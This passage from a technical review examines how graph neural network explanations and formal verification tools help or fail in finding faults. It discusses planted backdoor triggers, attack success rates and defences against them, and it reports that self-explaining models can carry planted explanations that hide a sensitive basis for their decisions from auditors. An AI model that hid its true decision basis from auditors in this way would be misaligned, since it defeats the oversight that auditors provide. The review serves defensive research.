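Agarwal and colleagues also derive limits on how much an explanation can change when the input changes slightly. But an explanation may change even if the input stays the same. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov tested GNNExplainer for this in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task* (2026), using a problem that network scientists understand well.

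The researchers generated random graphs of two types, each graph with 300 nodes. In the first type, links join random pairs of nodes, so most nodes have a similar number of links. In the second, new nodes are more likely to attach to well-connected ones, which produces a few hubs. The number of links per node should therefore be a strong clue to a graph's type. The researchers gave the GNNs this number as a feature, along with other measures of each node's surroundings, such as how many of its neighbours are linked to each other. They also scrambled four real networks, including the Internet and US airports, to different degrees and trained GNNs to recognise the degree of scrambling.

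The GNNs classified perfectly, but the feature importances from GNNExplainer varied a lot with the GNN's design, number of layers, size of internal representations and random seed. These importances often disagreed with what theory would suggest. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov call the variation between seeds particularly alarming.

The variation could come from at least two sources, the GNN and the explainer. Training with a new seed produces a new GNN. Since the features overlap in content, two perfect GNNs may rely on different ones, and an explainer should then give different answers. A mismatch with theory is equally ambiguous, because a GNN need not use the feature that a scientist would. But if GNNExplainer gives different answers for the same trained GNN, the user cannot rely on a single run. Someone debugging a fixed model can check this by repeating the explanation with several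 seeds. Even then, two different answers can both be true, as with node 0 and its two visited neighbours.

### Models that explain themselves

Some GNNs produce an attribution as part of their computation. One component selects a subgraph, and a second predicts the class from it. This seems to guarantee faithfulness, because the second component receives only that subgraph.

*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines why these GNNs often select a different subgraph when the one they selected is fed back in. The first component scores each link from the messages around it, which change when neighbouring links are weakened or removed. In four GNNs trained on a synthetic dataset, the scores of the truly important links hardly changed, and most of the changes affected a subset of the unimportant links. A strong penalty on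 the explanation's size made the important links unstable too, and accuracy fell from about 95–97% to 81% at the strongest setting.

Tai and colleagues use the instability to clean up the explanation. If a link scores $m^{(1)}$ on the first run and $m^{(2)}$ on the second, its corrected score is

$$\max\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\,|m^{(1)} - m^{(2)}|)\,m^{(1)}\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\eta = 1$, a link that drops from 0.9 to 0.4 ends up at 0.45, below a link that scores 0.8 both times. The correction adds only about 4–6% to the computation. It improves explanations when the misleading links are the unstable ones, and a link that is wrong on both runs keeps its score.

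A more basic problem is that explanations of this sort can have nothing to do with how the model infers the class. According to Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, many self-explaining GNNs can give such explanations and still predict as well as possible. Suppose the first component works out the class from a sensitive attribute, such as a person's ethnicity. It could then select a harmless node of one type for class 1 and of another type for class 2. The second component would predict correctly from that node, and the sensitive attribute would never appear in an explanation.

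Azzolin, Teso and colleagues report that attackers can plant such explanations, that these explanations can also arise naturally, and that most faithfulness metrics can fail to detect them. An auditor who relied on those metrics could therefore approve a GNN whose explanations hide the fault the auditor is looking for. The researchers propose a new metric that marks such explanations as unfaithful.

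### Subgraphs that provably suffice

A *prime implicant explanation* comes with a stronger guarantee. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) defines it for graphs. A subgraph $R$ of the input $G$ is a prime implicant explanation if deleting any combination of the nodes and links outside $R$ leaves the GNN's prediction unchanged, and no smaller part of $R$ has this property.

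A prime implicant explanation must meet a stricter condition than the smallest subgraph that gets the same prediction on its own, which is what popular self-explaining GNNs aim for under idealised conditions. Consider two classifiers, one that checks whether a graph has at least one link and one that checks whether every node has a link. Both accept a triangle, and both accept a single link with its two end nodes. The single link is therefore the smallest explanation for both, and it does not reveal which rule the classifier follows. But if the triangle's third node is present without its links, the second classifier rejects the graph. Its prime implicant explanation therefore needs two of the three links, while the first classifier's needs only one, so these explanations distinguish the two rules.

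Prime implicant explanations also account for the conflicting fidelity scores when node 0 has two visited neighbours. The link from node 1 and the link from node 2 are each a prime implicant explanation. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues show that a part of the graph is fully sufficient if it contains at least one such explanation, and necessary to any degree only if it overlaps with all of them. The link from node 1 alone is therefore fully sufficient but not at all necessary, because it doesn't overlap with the link from node 2.

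Prime implicant explanations can be slow to compute and large. The number of graphs to check doubles with every link outside the explanation. For a classifier that checks whether every node in a 1,000-node graph has a link, a prime implicant explanation must cover all the nodes, so it contains at least 500 links, too many to take in at a glance.

Researchers prove that a part suffices with the same tools that others use to prove properties of networks. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) treats sufficiency as a verification query for neural networks in general: with the selected features fixed, can any allowed values of the others change the output? Answering it is NP-complete, so all known methods may take exponentially long on hard cases. To reduce the work, the paper merges neurons that behave alike, proves sufficiency for the smaller network, and carries the proof over to the original.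 *A Logic for Reasoning About Aggregate-Combine Graph Neural Networks* (2024) uses a single logic both to search for a minimal reason behind a GNN's prediction and to verify its robustness.

Explanations for groups of predictions are also hard to check. Chen et al. (2024), in *View-based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, summarise many explanatory subgraphs by a few recurring patterns. They prove that checking such a summary is NP-complete even for a fixed GNN. Finding where a pattern occurs in a graph is enough to make the problem hard.

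Monotonic GNNs are an exception. Running the reference model for breadth-first search once on the explanation alone shows whether the explanation is sufficient for "visited", much like the one-run test for sound rules.

### From one graph to every graph

The guarantee of a prime implicant explanation covers only deletions from a single input. A user may assume it extends to other inputs, for example that any molecule with the marked group will cause mutations. In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two claims and show that the wider one is often impossible to satisfy.

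A graph has no sufficient explanation, meaning no part of it guarantees its label, if it lies inside another graph with a different label. For example, MUTAG contains a mutagenic molecule that is a subgraph of a non-mutagenic one. Every part of the first molecule is also part of the second, so even the whole first molecule does not guarantee the label "mutagenic". Weinbauer and colleagues prove that an explainer can give sufficient explanations for all inputs if and only if no such pair exists. They found such pairs in nine of the ten molecule, protein and text datasets they examined. In MUTAG, 14% of the molecules lie inside a differently labelled one.

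They calculate these figures from the labels in the data, so the figures apply to any classifier that reproduces those labels. A faulty GNN may have more or fewer such pairs. Marking enough of the input always satisfies the narrower claim, which covers only deletions. But Weinbauer and colleagues show that for some tasks, such explanations carry no information about the classifier.

In the breadth-first search model, which is monotonic, a subgraph can guarantee the prediction "visited" but not "unvisited", because adding a link from a visited node would change "unvisited" to "visited". The model predicts "unvisited" when no incoming neighbour is visited, and an attribution cannot express this absence, however good the explainer, because it only marks parts of the graph. A property can express it as the condition that all incoming neighbours are unvisited.

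In other respects the two kinds of explanation overlap. A sound Datalog rule gives the wide form of sufficiency, because the small graph described in its body guarantees the conclusion in every larger graph that contains it. If an explainer marked the same small graph in one input, the same guarantee would hold, but the user would not know this without the proof.

### Proved and likely properties

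A likely property is inferred only from a sample, but the sample can be strong evidence. If 300 randomly chosen inputs meet the condition and none breaks the property, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such inputs are exceptions. This assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the sample, which is not true when an attacker chooses them deliberately. A random sample can also miss rare faults. If a backdoor's trigger appears in one of every 10,000 inputs, a random sample of 1,000 will miss it about 90% of the time.

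A proof excludes all exceptions within its scope, and the computation it requires depends heavily on that scope. The widest scope is all graphs. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* studies whether a property holds on all graphs for GNNs that store numbers with a fixed number of bits, as real software does. In the paper's example, a GNN detects bots in a social network, and the property is that every account that sends at least 100 messages per minute gets a bot score of at least 0.6, whatever the rest of the social network looks like.

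The proof procedure assumes that the property is false and tries to build a graph that breaks it. It starts with a single node, guesses values for the intermediate steps of the GNN's calculation, and adds neighbours that would send the required messages. When two requirements contradict each other, it abandons the guess. If all guesses fail, the property is true. Otherwise, the finished graph is a counterexample that an engineer can inspect. A 32-bit number has about four billion possible values, so the number of guesses can become enormous. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so moderate memory is enough, but a fast general method probably doesn't exist. There is a prototype of the procedure in Python.

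This is a statement about the worst case. For mean-based GNNs with non-negative weights, the one-run test for sound rules is far cheaper.

### Verifying the surroundings of one input

Existing tools for unrestricted GNNs mostly prove narrower statements. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents GNNev, which proves that no allowed change to one input alters the prediction. The user specifies which links may change, how many changes are allowed in total and per node, and the range of each feature. GNNev works for GNNs that aggregate by sum, maximum or mean.

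Like Marabou, GNNev searches for a counterexample, here a changed input for which another class scores at least as high as the predicted one. It uses one yes-or-no variable for each changeable link. To save time, it starts with only the GNN's last layer and lets that layer's inputs take any values within calculated limits. If no counterexample exists even then, the prediction is safe. Otherwise, GNNev adds the preceding layer and tries again.

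Liu and colleagues gave the tool at most 300 seconds per prediction. For three-layer GNNs that sum their messages, with up to two deleted links, it solved every case within 40 seconds on Cora and 120 seconds on CiteSeer, both citation datasets. ENZYMES, a dataset of protein graphs, was much harder. With up to two deletions from 40 links, a user could simply try all 821 combinations. A solver becomes necessary with more deletions, or with features that can take any value in a range. The computation needed grows quickly with the number of links that can change.

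The failures that GNNev finds may be more useful for debugging than its proofs. One dataset for detecting fraudulent Amazon users includes username length as a feature. When Liu and colleagues let only this feature vary, between 1 and 10, a mean-based GNN's prediction changed for 29.1% of the accounts they tested. An expert can see that a fraud detector should not depend so much on username length, even without a specification of fraud.

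GNNev, which was built to verify properties, could also check an attribution. If the user lets any number of links be deleted, but only outside the explanation, a proof from GNNev means that the explanation is sufficient no matter how many of those links are removed.

*Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents GNNV, a tool for verifying GNNs on a fixed graph whose node and edge features are uncertain. This suits power grids, where the connections are known but the voltages and line properties are subject to error. GNNV calculates a set that contains every output the GNN could produce from the allowed feature values. If the whole set lies within safe limits, the GNN is safe for all those values.

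GNNV treats the linear steps exactly and approximates the ReLUs. For inputs between −1 and 2, a ReLU's output stays at 0 until the input passes 0, then rises to 2. GNNV replaces this bent line with the triangle around it. At an input of 0, the triangle allows outputs up to about 0.67, but the true output is 0. The calculated set of outputs is therefore too large, and if it crosses the safe limits, the user cannot tell whether the GNN or the approximation caused this. GNNev avoids this ambiguity but may run out of time. Tumlin and colleagues tested GNNV on grids with up to 118 connection points, and report tighter guarantees than an earlier tool, CORA, on graph classification.

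Stability under small changes is also a limited goal. A GNN that outputs "unvisited" for every node of every graph passes any such test.

### True statements that do not help

An explanation may be useless for finding a fault even if it is proved sound. For example, the rule "a node with a visited incoming neighbour becomes visited" is sound for both the breadth-first search model with the forgotten self-link and the correct model. An expert could read the rule and its proof without learning that anything is wrong. The attribution for node 0, which marks the link from node 1, is also a prime implicant explanation in both models.

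A statement can reveal a fault only if it is true of the faulty model and false of a correct one. The rule that a visited node with only unvisited neighbours becomes unvisited meets this condition for the missing self-link, and it would be useful even if it were only likely to hold, with a few exceptions. Attributions can also lead to a fault without any guarantee, if someone then tests the suspicion on the model, as McCloskey and colleagues did with their edited molecules.

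Proof matters more when someone wants to conclude that a fault is absent, for instance after a repair, because it rules out, within its scope, rare failures that a sample could miss. The table compares the methods' guarantees.

| Method | Claim | Scope | Proof or estimate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Keeping or removing the explained part changes the output by a given amount | One input | Measurement, which unfamiliar graphs can distort | Two or three runs of the GNN |
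| GInX-Eval | The GNN cannot make up for the loss of the marked links | A dataset | Estimate, for a further trained GNN | Extra training at each level of removal |
| Limit on unfaithfulness | The outputs with and without the unmarked parts differ by at most a given amount | One node and slight variations of it | Proof, but the limit may be too high to matter | Low |
| Prime implicant explanation | No deletion outside the marked part changes the prediction | All completions of one explanation within one input | Proof | Can grow exponentially with the size of the input |
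| GNNev | No allowed change alters the prediction | One input and a chosen range of changes | Proof or counterexample | Seconds to minutes, and sometimes over the 300-second limit |
| GNNV | The output stays within safe limits | One graph with uncertain features | Proof or no answer | Moderate, as approximation avoids exponential branching |
| GNN-Infer, small structures | A condition on the features leads to a given output | All inputs of one structure | Proof | About four hours for 1,000 graphs, including the next step |
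| GNN-Infer, whole graphs | The same, with a condition on the surroundings | Graphs that contain the structure | Estimate from a sample | Included above |
| LogicXGNN | Rules give the same class as the GNN | A sample of graphs | Estimate | Training of several decision trees |
| Sound rules for monotonic and mean-based GNNs | The GNN predicts every conclusion of the rule | All inputs | Proof, given non-negative weights | One or a few runs per simple rule, but many rules to try |
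| Verification of quantised GNNs | A condition on a node leads to a given range of outputs | All inputs | Proof or counterexample | PSPACE-complete |

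## Finding and fixing known faults without human participants

A true explanation, even a proved one, may not help anyone find a fault. To test whether explanations help, researchers need faults whose causes they already know, and natural faults seldom meet that requirement. When a fake-account detector makes a mistake, for example, several causes may fit the symptom, and nobody can be sure which is correct. Researchers therefore plant defects in the data or the model, run an explainer or a property-inference tool, and compare its output with what they planted. A computer can do the comparison, so the tests are easy to repeat on many models.

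A GNN may not learn a defect that researchers put into its training data. If they colour images of digits so that the colour indicates the digit, the GNN may still rely on the shape, in which case an explainer is right to ignore the colour. Backdoors reduce this uncertainty because researchers can measure the attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger for which the GNN gives the attacker's chosen output. A rate near 100% shows that the GNN has learned to respond to the trigger. Building a fault into the weights by hand leaves even less doubt, but is practical only for very small models, such as the one for breadth-first search.

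### When the planted answer is not the model's answer

Many tests of explainers use planted patterns that aren't faults, such as the house-shaped subgraphs in Ying and colleagues' experiments. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) identifies several pitfalls in these tests, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) summarises those pitfalls.

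The GNN might not use the planted pattern. Suppose every graph contains either a house or a grid, and the GNN has to say which. It can output "house" by default and switch to "grid" only when it finds a grid. This GNN is always right, but no part of a house causes the answer "house". An explainer that highlights the house would get a perfect score for a false explanation.

The pattern may also contain more evidence than the GNN needs. A house consists of a square and a triangular roof, with six links in total. If nothing else in the graphs contains a triangle, the GNN can recognise a house from the three links of the roof. An explainer that correctly marks only these three links gets a recall of just 50%, because the planted answer includes all six.

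In other datasets, a trivial method can find the pattern without running the GNN. If the pattern always surrounds the node being explained, marking the nearest nodes will find it. PageRank, which scores nodes by how well connected they are, is another trivial baseline. According to Chaszczewicz, a 2022 comparison by Amara and colleagues found that such baselines almost always beat the more sophisticated explainers on the early synthetic datasets.

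Finally, the GNN may have learned the task badly, or its design may force it to process nodes outside the pattern. In either case, the explainer can get a low score for describing the GNN correctly. This problem is especially serious for debugging, where the GNN is assumed to be faulty. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, also warns that it is not always clear whether a model used the supposedly true explanation.

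To avoid these problems, Faber and colleagues built three new datasets, which appear in the code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* as "infection", "community" and "saturation". None of the explainers they tested did well on all three.

### GraphXAI

In *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) present GraphXAI, a software library that includes ShapeGGen, a generator of artificial graphs. They designed ShapeGGen so that its planted answers are neither redundant nor trivial to find and a GNN can learn the task well. Users can vary the size of the graphs and of the planted patterns, the share of node features that carry information about the label, and whether linked nodes tend to be alike. GraphXAI also scores random explanations, which shows how much of an explainer's score could be due to chance.

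Some graphs have more than one correct explanation. In the MUTAG dataset of molecules, for instance, a carbon ring with either an NH₂ or an NO₂ group is a valid reason to call a molecule mutagenic. GraphXAI therefore compares an explanation $M^p$ with each valid answer $M^g$ in a set $\zeta$ and keeps the best result:

$$\mathrm{accuracy} = \max_{M^g \in \zeta}\ \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of correctly marked elements, $FP$ the number of wrongly marked ones, and $FN$ the number the explainer missed. If the answer is a five-node house and an explainer marks three of its nodes plus one node outside it, the explainer's accuracy is 3/(3+1+2) = 0.5.

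Scoring an explainer by its best match avoids penalising it for picking one of several valid answers. But if a molecule contains both groups and the GNN relies only on NO₂, an explainer that highlights NH₂ also gets a full score. The generator may avoid redundant answers, but this score on real molecules doesn't show which answer the GNN uses.

Agarwal and colleagues tested eight explainers. SubgraphX did best on the artificial datasets, with explanations 146% more accurate on average than those of the other methods. No explainer did well on every measure. For node features, the best explainer was only 0.001 better than random choice on a score for unfaithfulness. This score is 0 if the GNN gives the same class probabilities from the explanation as from the full input, and it approaches 1 as they diverge.

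The explainers were also much less faithful when the planted pattern was a house than when it was a triangle. For the larger patterns, the average unfaithfulness was 0.75. Part of this gap may arise because the researchers kept only the top 25% of nodes, links or features in every explanation. If the GNN needs more than a quarter of the neighbourhood, no explainer can be faithful under this limit.

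One experiment comes close to planting a fault. The researchers generated graphs in which the correct label depends on a protected attribute, such as a person's sex, and trained GNNs on them. They then flipped the attribute and checked whether the explanation changed. Most explainers gave nearly the same explanation, and Agarwal and colleagues conclude that these explainers fail to capture the unfairness. This measurement alone does not support that conclusion, because an explainer that correctly marks the protected attribute both before and after the flip would also give two similar explanations.

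Later comparisons have not settled which explainer is best, and Chaszczewicz lists several that contradict each other. For example, SubgraphX performed best on GraphXAI's artificial graphs, but gradient-based methods performed best on three real datasets in the same study. In another study, researchers recommended explainers according to the user's needs, but the best explainer on a new dataset was one they had not recommended for any purpose. The studies used different datasets, GNNs and scores, so a practitioner can't assume that the best explainer in one study will find a fault elsewhere.

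### Vulnerable lines in software

Some GNNs take a program represented as a graph and predict whether it contains a security vulnerability. When programmers fix a vulnerability, the lines they change show where it was. Researchers can then check whether an explainer marks those lines, without having to plant a vulnerability themselves.

This task differs from debugging a GNN because the fault is in the program the GNN reads. A good explanation would help a programmer repair that program even if the GNN works perfectly. The results still matter for debugging GNNs because they show whether explainers point to the places experts consider relevant.

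*Beyond Fidelity* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested five explainers on four GNN-based vulnerability detectors. It used the SARD dataset, where most detectors have F-scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 90%, and the Fan dataset of over 10,000 vulnerable functions from real projects, where all the detectors do much worse. It distinguished the lines that trigger a vulnerability from the lines a programmer must change to fix it. In one example, a program reserves memory for 50 characters and later copies 99 characters from it. The copying line triggers the error, but the fix is to reserve more memory.

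The explainers did poorly on both kinds of line. GradCAM, a gradient-based method originally developed for images, had the best coverage of triggering lines, at about 80%. The other four covered fewer triggering lines than a random choice in most cases. For two of the detectors on the Fan dataset, all five explainers covered fewer of the lines to be fixed than a random choice did. For a third detector, IVDetect, GNNExplainer was only 1 to 4 percentage points better than random.

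Explanations with high fidelity still missed many of the lines that trigger a fault or need fixing. For GNNExplainer applied to the detector IVDetect on the SARD dataset, fidelity was between 74% and 92%, but the explanations covered 7% to 64% of triggering lines and 18% to 66% of lines to be fixed. DeepLift, another explainer, had the highest fidelity on two detectors but found fewer triggering lines than random choice.

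Low coverage can mean that the explainers are wrong or that the detectors don't use the relevant lines. Cheng and colleagues found evidence of the second problem. They repaired some vulnerable programs by hand, in ways that differed from the fixes in the dataset, and the detectors still classified many of the repaired programs as vulnerable. The detectors made fewer such errors on the dataset's fixes. Irrelevant features of the text also affected their predictions. An explainer that marks an irrelevant line may therefore have correctly found a fault in the detector, yet still get a low coverage score.

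Another reason to doubt triggering lines as a standard is that the copying line is the same before and after the fix, so a GNN can learn to tell the two versions apart without relying on it. The lines to be fixed are a better standard, although the Fan labels contain errors because it is hard to trace which changed lines belong to a vulnerability.

*Vulnerability Detection with Fine-grained Interpretations* (2021), which introduced IVDetect, reports an earlier and seemingly more favourable result. GNNExplainer's accuracy in pointing to vulnerable statements was only 5% when it marked one statement, which would save a programmer the most work, but rose to 73% when it marked ten. Attention weights reached 65% and gradients 67%. The comparison has no random baseline, and ten marked statements will often include the right one by luck.

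Other researchers have improved what explanations are compared against. *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection* (2024) scores explanations separately on whether they include the lines changed in the fix and whether the detector still reports a vulnerability when the marked part is removed. Separate scores make it easier to spot explanations that are true of the detector but irrelevant to the vulnerability. *Coca* (2024) uses a dataset with annotated vulnerability contexts instead of changed lines. Its own explainer substantially outperformed the others on this dataset, and an explainer based on attention weights did extremely poorly.

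### Inferred properties against backdoors

For faults in the GNN itself, the most direct test of inferred properties is the backdoor experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. They assume that the developers have the training data, which may be poisoned, and a clean test set, but don't know the trigger or which training samples carry it. GNN-Infer first infers properties from the poisoned GNN. It then looks for properties with three characteristics of a backdoor:

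- The condition is rare in training. Of the training samples that contain the property's structure, about 10% or fewer meet its full condition. Nguyen and colleagues call this share the support rate.
- The condition is much rarer in clean data. The support rate on the test set is less than 5% of the rate on the training set.
- The property overrides others. When a sample meets the conditions of both the suspicious property and an ordinary one, the GNN follows the suspicious one at least 80% of the time on average.

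Suppose the fake-account detector's training and test data each contain 1,000 accounts with a "like" link to at least one page. If 50 of the training accounts like the suspicious page, the support rate is 0.05, which is low enough. The rate on clean data must then be below 0.0025, so at most two test accounts may like the page. If 40 of the 50 accounts also meet the condition of an ordinary property that predicts "fake", the GNN must classify at least 32 of those 40 as "real" for the page to count as overriding that property.

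GNN-Infer removes the links of every subgraph that matches a property with all three characteristics. Nguyen and colleagues tested this defence against UGBA, a backdoor attack that carefully chooses the nodes to which it attaches triggers. They used two common GNN designs, GCN and GraphSAGE, on the citation datasets Cora and PubMed, and compared the defence with two baselines. Prune removes links between nodes whose internal representations differ a lot, and Prune+LD also discards the labels of these nodes. The table shows the attack success rate under each defence.

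| GNN and dataset | No defence | Prune | Prune+LD | GNN-Infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora | 99.6% | 99.1% | 99.3% | 83.4% |
| GraphSAGE, Cora | 99.6% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 95.9% |
| GCN, PubMed | 97.2% | 97.3% | 95.1% | 91.4% |
| GraphSAGE, PubMed | 94.2% | 92.9% | 93.1% | 89.3% |

Nguyen and colleagues describe the defence as up to 30 times better than the baselines, a figure that compares reductions in the attack's success rate. For the GCN on Cora, GNN-Infer lowered the rate by 16.2 percentage points and Prune lowered it by 0.5, a ratio of 32, but the attack still worked on five out of six attempts against GNN-Infer. On the other three model-dataset pairs, GNN-Infer lowered the rate by 3.7 to 5.8 points, about 2.5 to 4 times the reduction from the better baseline. A defender would hardly notice the smallest of these reductions, from 99.6% to 95.9%.

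The baselines were also easy to beat. Nguyen and colleagues chose them because they are widely used, but note that the baselines have trouble detecting the backdoors that UGBA plants. Neither baseline is an explainer, so the experiment does not show that properties are better than attributions. GNN-Infer also starts from GNNExplainer's attributions, so those attributions contributed to every result in the last column.

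Accuracy on clean data fell by at most 2.3 percentage points and rose slightly on PubMed. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the properties isolate the backdoor precisely. But accuracy would also change little if the defence removed few links, or mostly links that don't matter. They do not report how many of the flagged properties described the real trigger, or the effect of removing the same number of links at random. Without these figures, it is unclear whether a person reading the flagged properties would have learned what the trigger was.

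Much of the information comes from comparing the training data with clean data. A property is suspicious if its condition is much more common in the training data. One could apply the same test to attributions by running an explainer on both datasets and looking for patterns that appear in the explanations for only one of them. This would have been a more informative baseline than Prune. The defence is also slow. Inferring the properties takes four hours, and the defence adds about two more.

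### Attributions against backdoors

Other researchers have used attributions to detect backdoors, mostly in GNNs that classify whole graphs. They assume that the prediction of a GNN with a backdoor depends only on the trigger, not on the rest of the graph, so the explanation should contain the trigger.

*Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* (2024) tested whether explainers can reveal the trigger in a backdoored graph. In an example from MUTAG, GNNExplainer worked almost perfectly. Its node mask kept only trigger nodes, and its link mask kept all six trigger links. In an example from PROTEINS, a dataset of protein graphs, it marked both clean and trigger features. In one from DBLP, it marked all the trigger nodes but missed most of the trigger links. PGExplainer and CaptumExplainer were similarly inconsistent. The paper concludes that the subgraphs these explainers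 mark are not reliable enough to detect backdoors.

It proposes examining the process of explanation as well as the result. It defines seven measures of this process, which together separated clean graphs from backdoored ones better than the subgraphs alone. Jiang and Li (2022), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability*, had already used a similar approach. They found that explanations of clean and backdoored graphs differ clearly in scores such as fidelity. Their defence uses these scores to flag suspicious graphs, then treats the most important subgraph of each as the likely trigger. They report that attack success fell considerably in all their settings.

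*XGBD* (2023) builds on the observation that GNNs rely on simple patterns for backdoored samples and on more complex ones for clean samples. It trains a GNN on the possibly poisoned data and extracts an explanatory subgraph from every training sample to find the backdoored ones. The paper found that the training loss, which measures how far the GNN's predictions are from the labels, differed too little between the two groups to separate them, although one might expect the GNN to learn an easy trigger faster. This supports the use of explanations, because a simpler signal did not suffice.

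Some attacks adapt the trigger to each graph, so *DMGNN* (2024) uses explanations of individual graphs rather than of the whole model. This is an advantage of attribution over inferred properties, because GNN-Infer has to find the same small structure many times before it can infer a property about it. If every poisoned graph contains a different trigger, it might not find any structure often enough.

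These results can't be ranked against GNN-Infer's. GNN-Infer classified single nodes in a citation network under attack by UGBA, while Jiang and Li and *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* looked for whole graphs that contain a trigger. Success on one task is weak evidence of success on the other. None of the studies discussed here tests attributions and inferred properties on the same faulty GNNs to compare how often each locates the fault.

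The successful attribution-based defences also have limited relevance for an expert who reads explanations. They calculate scores over many graphs, and the marked subgraph that a person would see was the less reliable signal. GNN-Infer's defence has the same limitation because it filters properties by frequency before anyone reads them. An attacker may also design the GNN to mislead such checks, as Azzolin and colleagues showed for self-explaining GNNs.

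### Repairing one layer

*Declarative Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates SliceGXQ, a system for both finding and repairing faults in GNNs. It is an interface to SliceGX, which explains GNNs layer by layer. Users write a short query that names the GNN, a node, a layer and the maximum size of the explanation, or enter the same information in a form.

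To explain an early layer, SliceGX cuts the GNN off after that layer and passes the result straight to the part that makes the final prediction. It then builds a connected subgraph by repeatedly adding the node that most improves the score

$$f = \gamma I + (1-\gamma) D$$

where $I$ measures how much the chosen nodes influence the prediction, $D$ measures how different their internal representations are, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two. The system also checks that keeping the subgraph preserves the prediction or that removing it changes the prediction, depending on what the user asked for.

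Yu and colleagues give an example of a three-layer GNN that detects fraud in YelpChi, a graph of reviews. A user asks for a diagnosis of node 5571. The GNN classifies a nearby node, 239, as "benign" in the explanations for layers 1 and 2 but as "fraud" in the explanation for layer 3. The user concludes that the third layer is the most likely source of the error and fine-tunes only that layer. Test accuracy rises from 0.7416 to 0.8389.

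Yu and colleagues state that the result illustrates the workflow and does not show a causal advantage of the third layer. To show one, they would have had to fine-tune the first and second layers in the same way and compare the results, because fine-tuning any layer might have helped if the original GNN just needed more training. A comparison with fine-tuning all three layers, which an engineer without an explanation would probably try first, would show whether the diagnosis has any practical benefit.

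The diagnosis is uncertain because the part of the GNN that makes the final prediction was trained on the output of layer 3. It may predict poorly from the output of layer 1 or 2 even if these layers work as intended. A change of class at layer 3 could therefore come from shortening the model rather than from a fault. SliceGXQ checks whether the shortened and original models behave consistently, but Yu and colleagues leave measuring how often explanations fail its checks to future work.

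The measure of success doesn't match the diagnosis either, because the user started from one node and the reported improvement is an average over the test set. Yu and colleagues do not say whether the GNN classified node 5571 correctly after the repair. Overall accuracy can also mislead in fraud detection. If most nodes are benign, a GNN can gain accuracy by flagging fewer nodes as fraud, even if it misses more real frauds.

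### Training on correct explanations

Another way to repair a GNN is to train it with information about which parts of the input should matter. In explanation-supervised training, the GNN outputs an explanation with each prediction, and training penalises errors in both. An expert who notices that a GNN relies on an irrelevant group of atoms could mark the right group in a few molecules and train the GNN so that its explanations match those marks.

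Teufel, Torresi and Friederich (2023), in *Quantifying the Intrinsic Usefulness of Attributional Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, tested how much this kind of training helps. They trained pairs of identical GNNs on the same data. One GNN saw only the labels, while the other also saw explanations. They repeated this 25 times and calculated the median difference in test accuracy:

$$\mathrm{STS} = \mathrm{median}(p_{exp} - p_{ref})$$

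Here $p_{exp}$ is the accuracy with explanations and $p_{ref}$ the accuracy without them.

The first experiments used artificial graphs in which a red pattern determines the class and a blue pattern is irrelevant. With 100 training graphs, correct explanations raised the accuracy of MEGAN, a GNN designed to learn from explanations, by 12 percentage points. Another method, GNES, gained 1 or 2 points, which was not statistically significant. The GNNs trained with GNES had barely learned to reproduce the explanations, so they could not benefit from them. With 500 training graphs, explanations no longer helped MEGAN either, because it reached about 98% accuracy from the labels alone.

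Teufel and colleagues then replaced parts of the explanations with random values. The benefit remained significant until about 40% of the values were random. Completely random explanations neither helped nor harmed the GNN, since they contained nothing to learn. Consistent errors did cause harm. When 80% or more of the explanations marked the blue pattern, the GNN became significantly worse than one that had seen no explanations. An expert with a wrong theory could therefore make a GNN worse by changing its explanations to fit that theory.

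They also tried explanations from several explainers on molecules in which a known group of atoms, a benzene ring with a nitro group, determines the label. They trained each GNN on only 10 molecules.

| Explanations used in training | Median gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct explanations | 13 points |
| MEGAN | 12 points |
| GNNExplainer | 9 points |
| Gradients | 7 points |
| Random | 1 point (not significant) |

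GNNExplainer's explanations evidently contained useful information about the task. However, the GNNs being explained had trained on far more than 10 other molecules from the same dataset, so the explanations may simply have reflected what those GNNs had learned from the additional data.

These experiments measure how well a new GNN learns a task from explanations, not whether explanations help remove a fault from an existing GNN. If a shortcut works on all the training data, correct explanations could in principle steer the GNN away from it, but the experiments don't test this. Someone repairing a large trained GNN also has more than 100 graphs, and Teufel and colleagues saw no benefit from explanations on their artificial task with 500 graphs.

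### Enforcing properties and correcting single errors

Properties can also guide repairs. Nguyen and colleagues describe methods for ordinary neural networks that search for new weights that make the network satisfy a list of required properties, then use a verifier to confirm the result. These methods don't work for GNNs, because they depend on verifiers for networks with fixed-length inputs. Newer tools such as GNNev might make such repairs possible for a limited range of changes to one graph. Another method, CARE, adjusts weights to remove a backdoor, but the poisoned samples must be identified in advance. Setting negative weights to zero, as in the work on sound rules, enforces only monotonicity and may not remove the fault.

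GNN-Infer's own defence filters suspicious links out of the input but doesn't change the GNN's weights, so the backdoor remains and works again if someone uses the GNN without the filter. By the definition of debugging used here, the defence is at best a partial repair.

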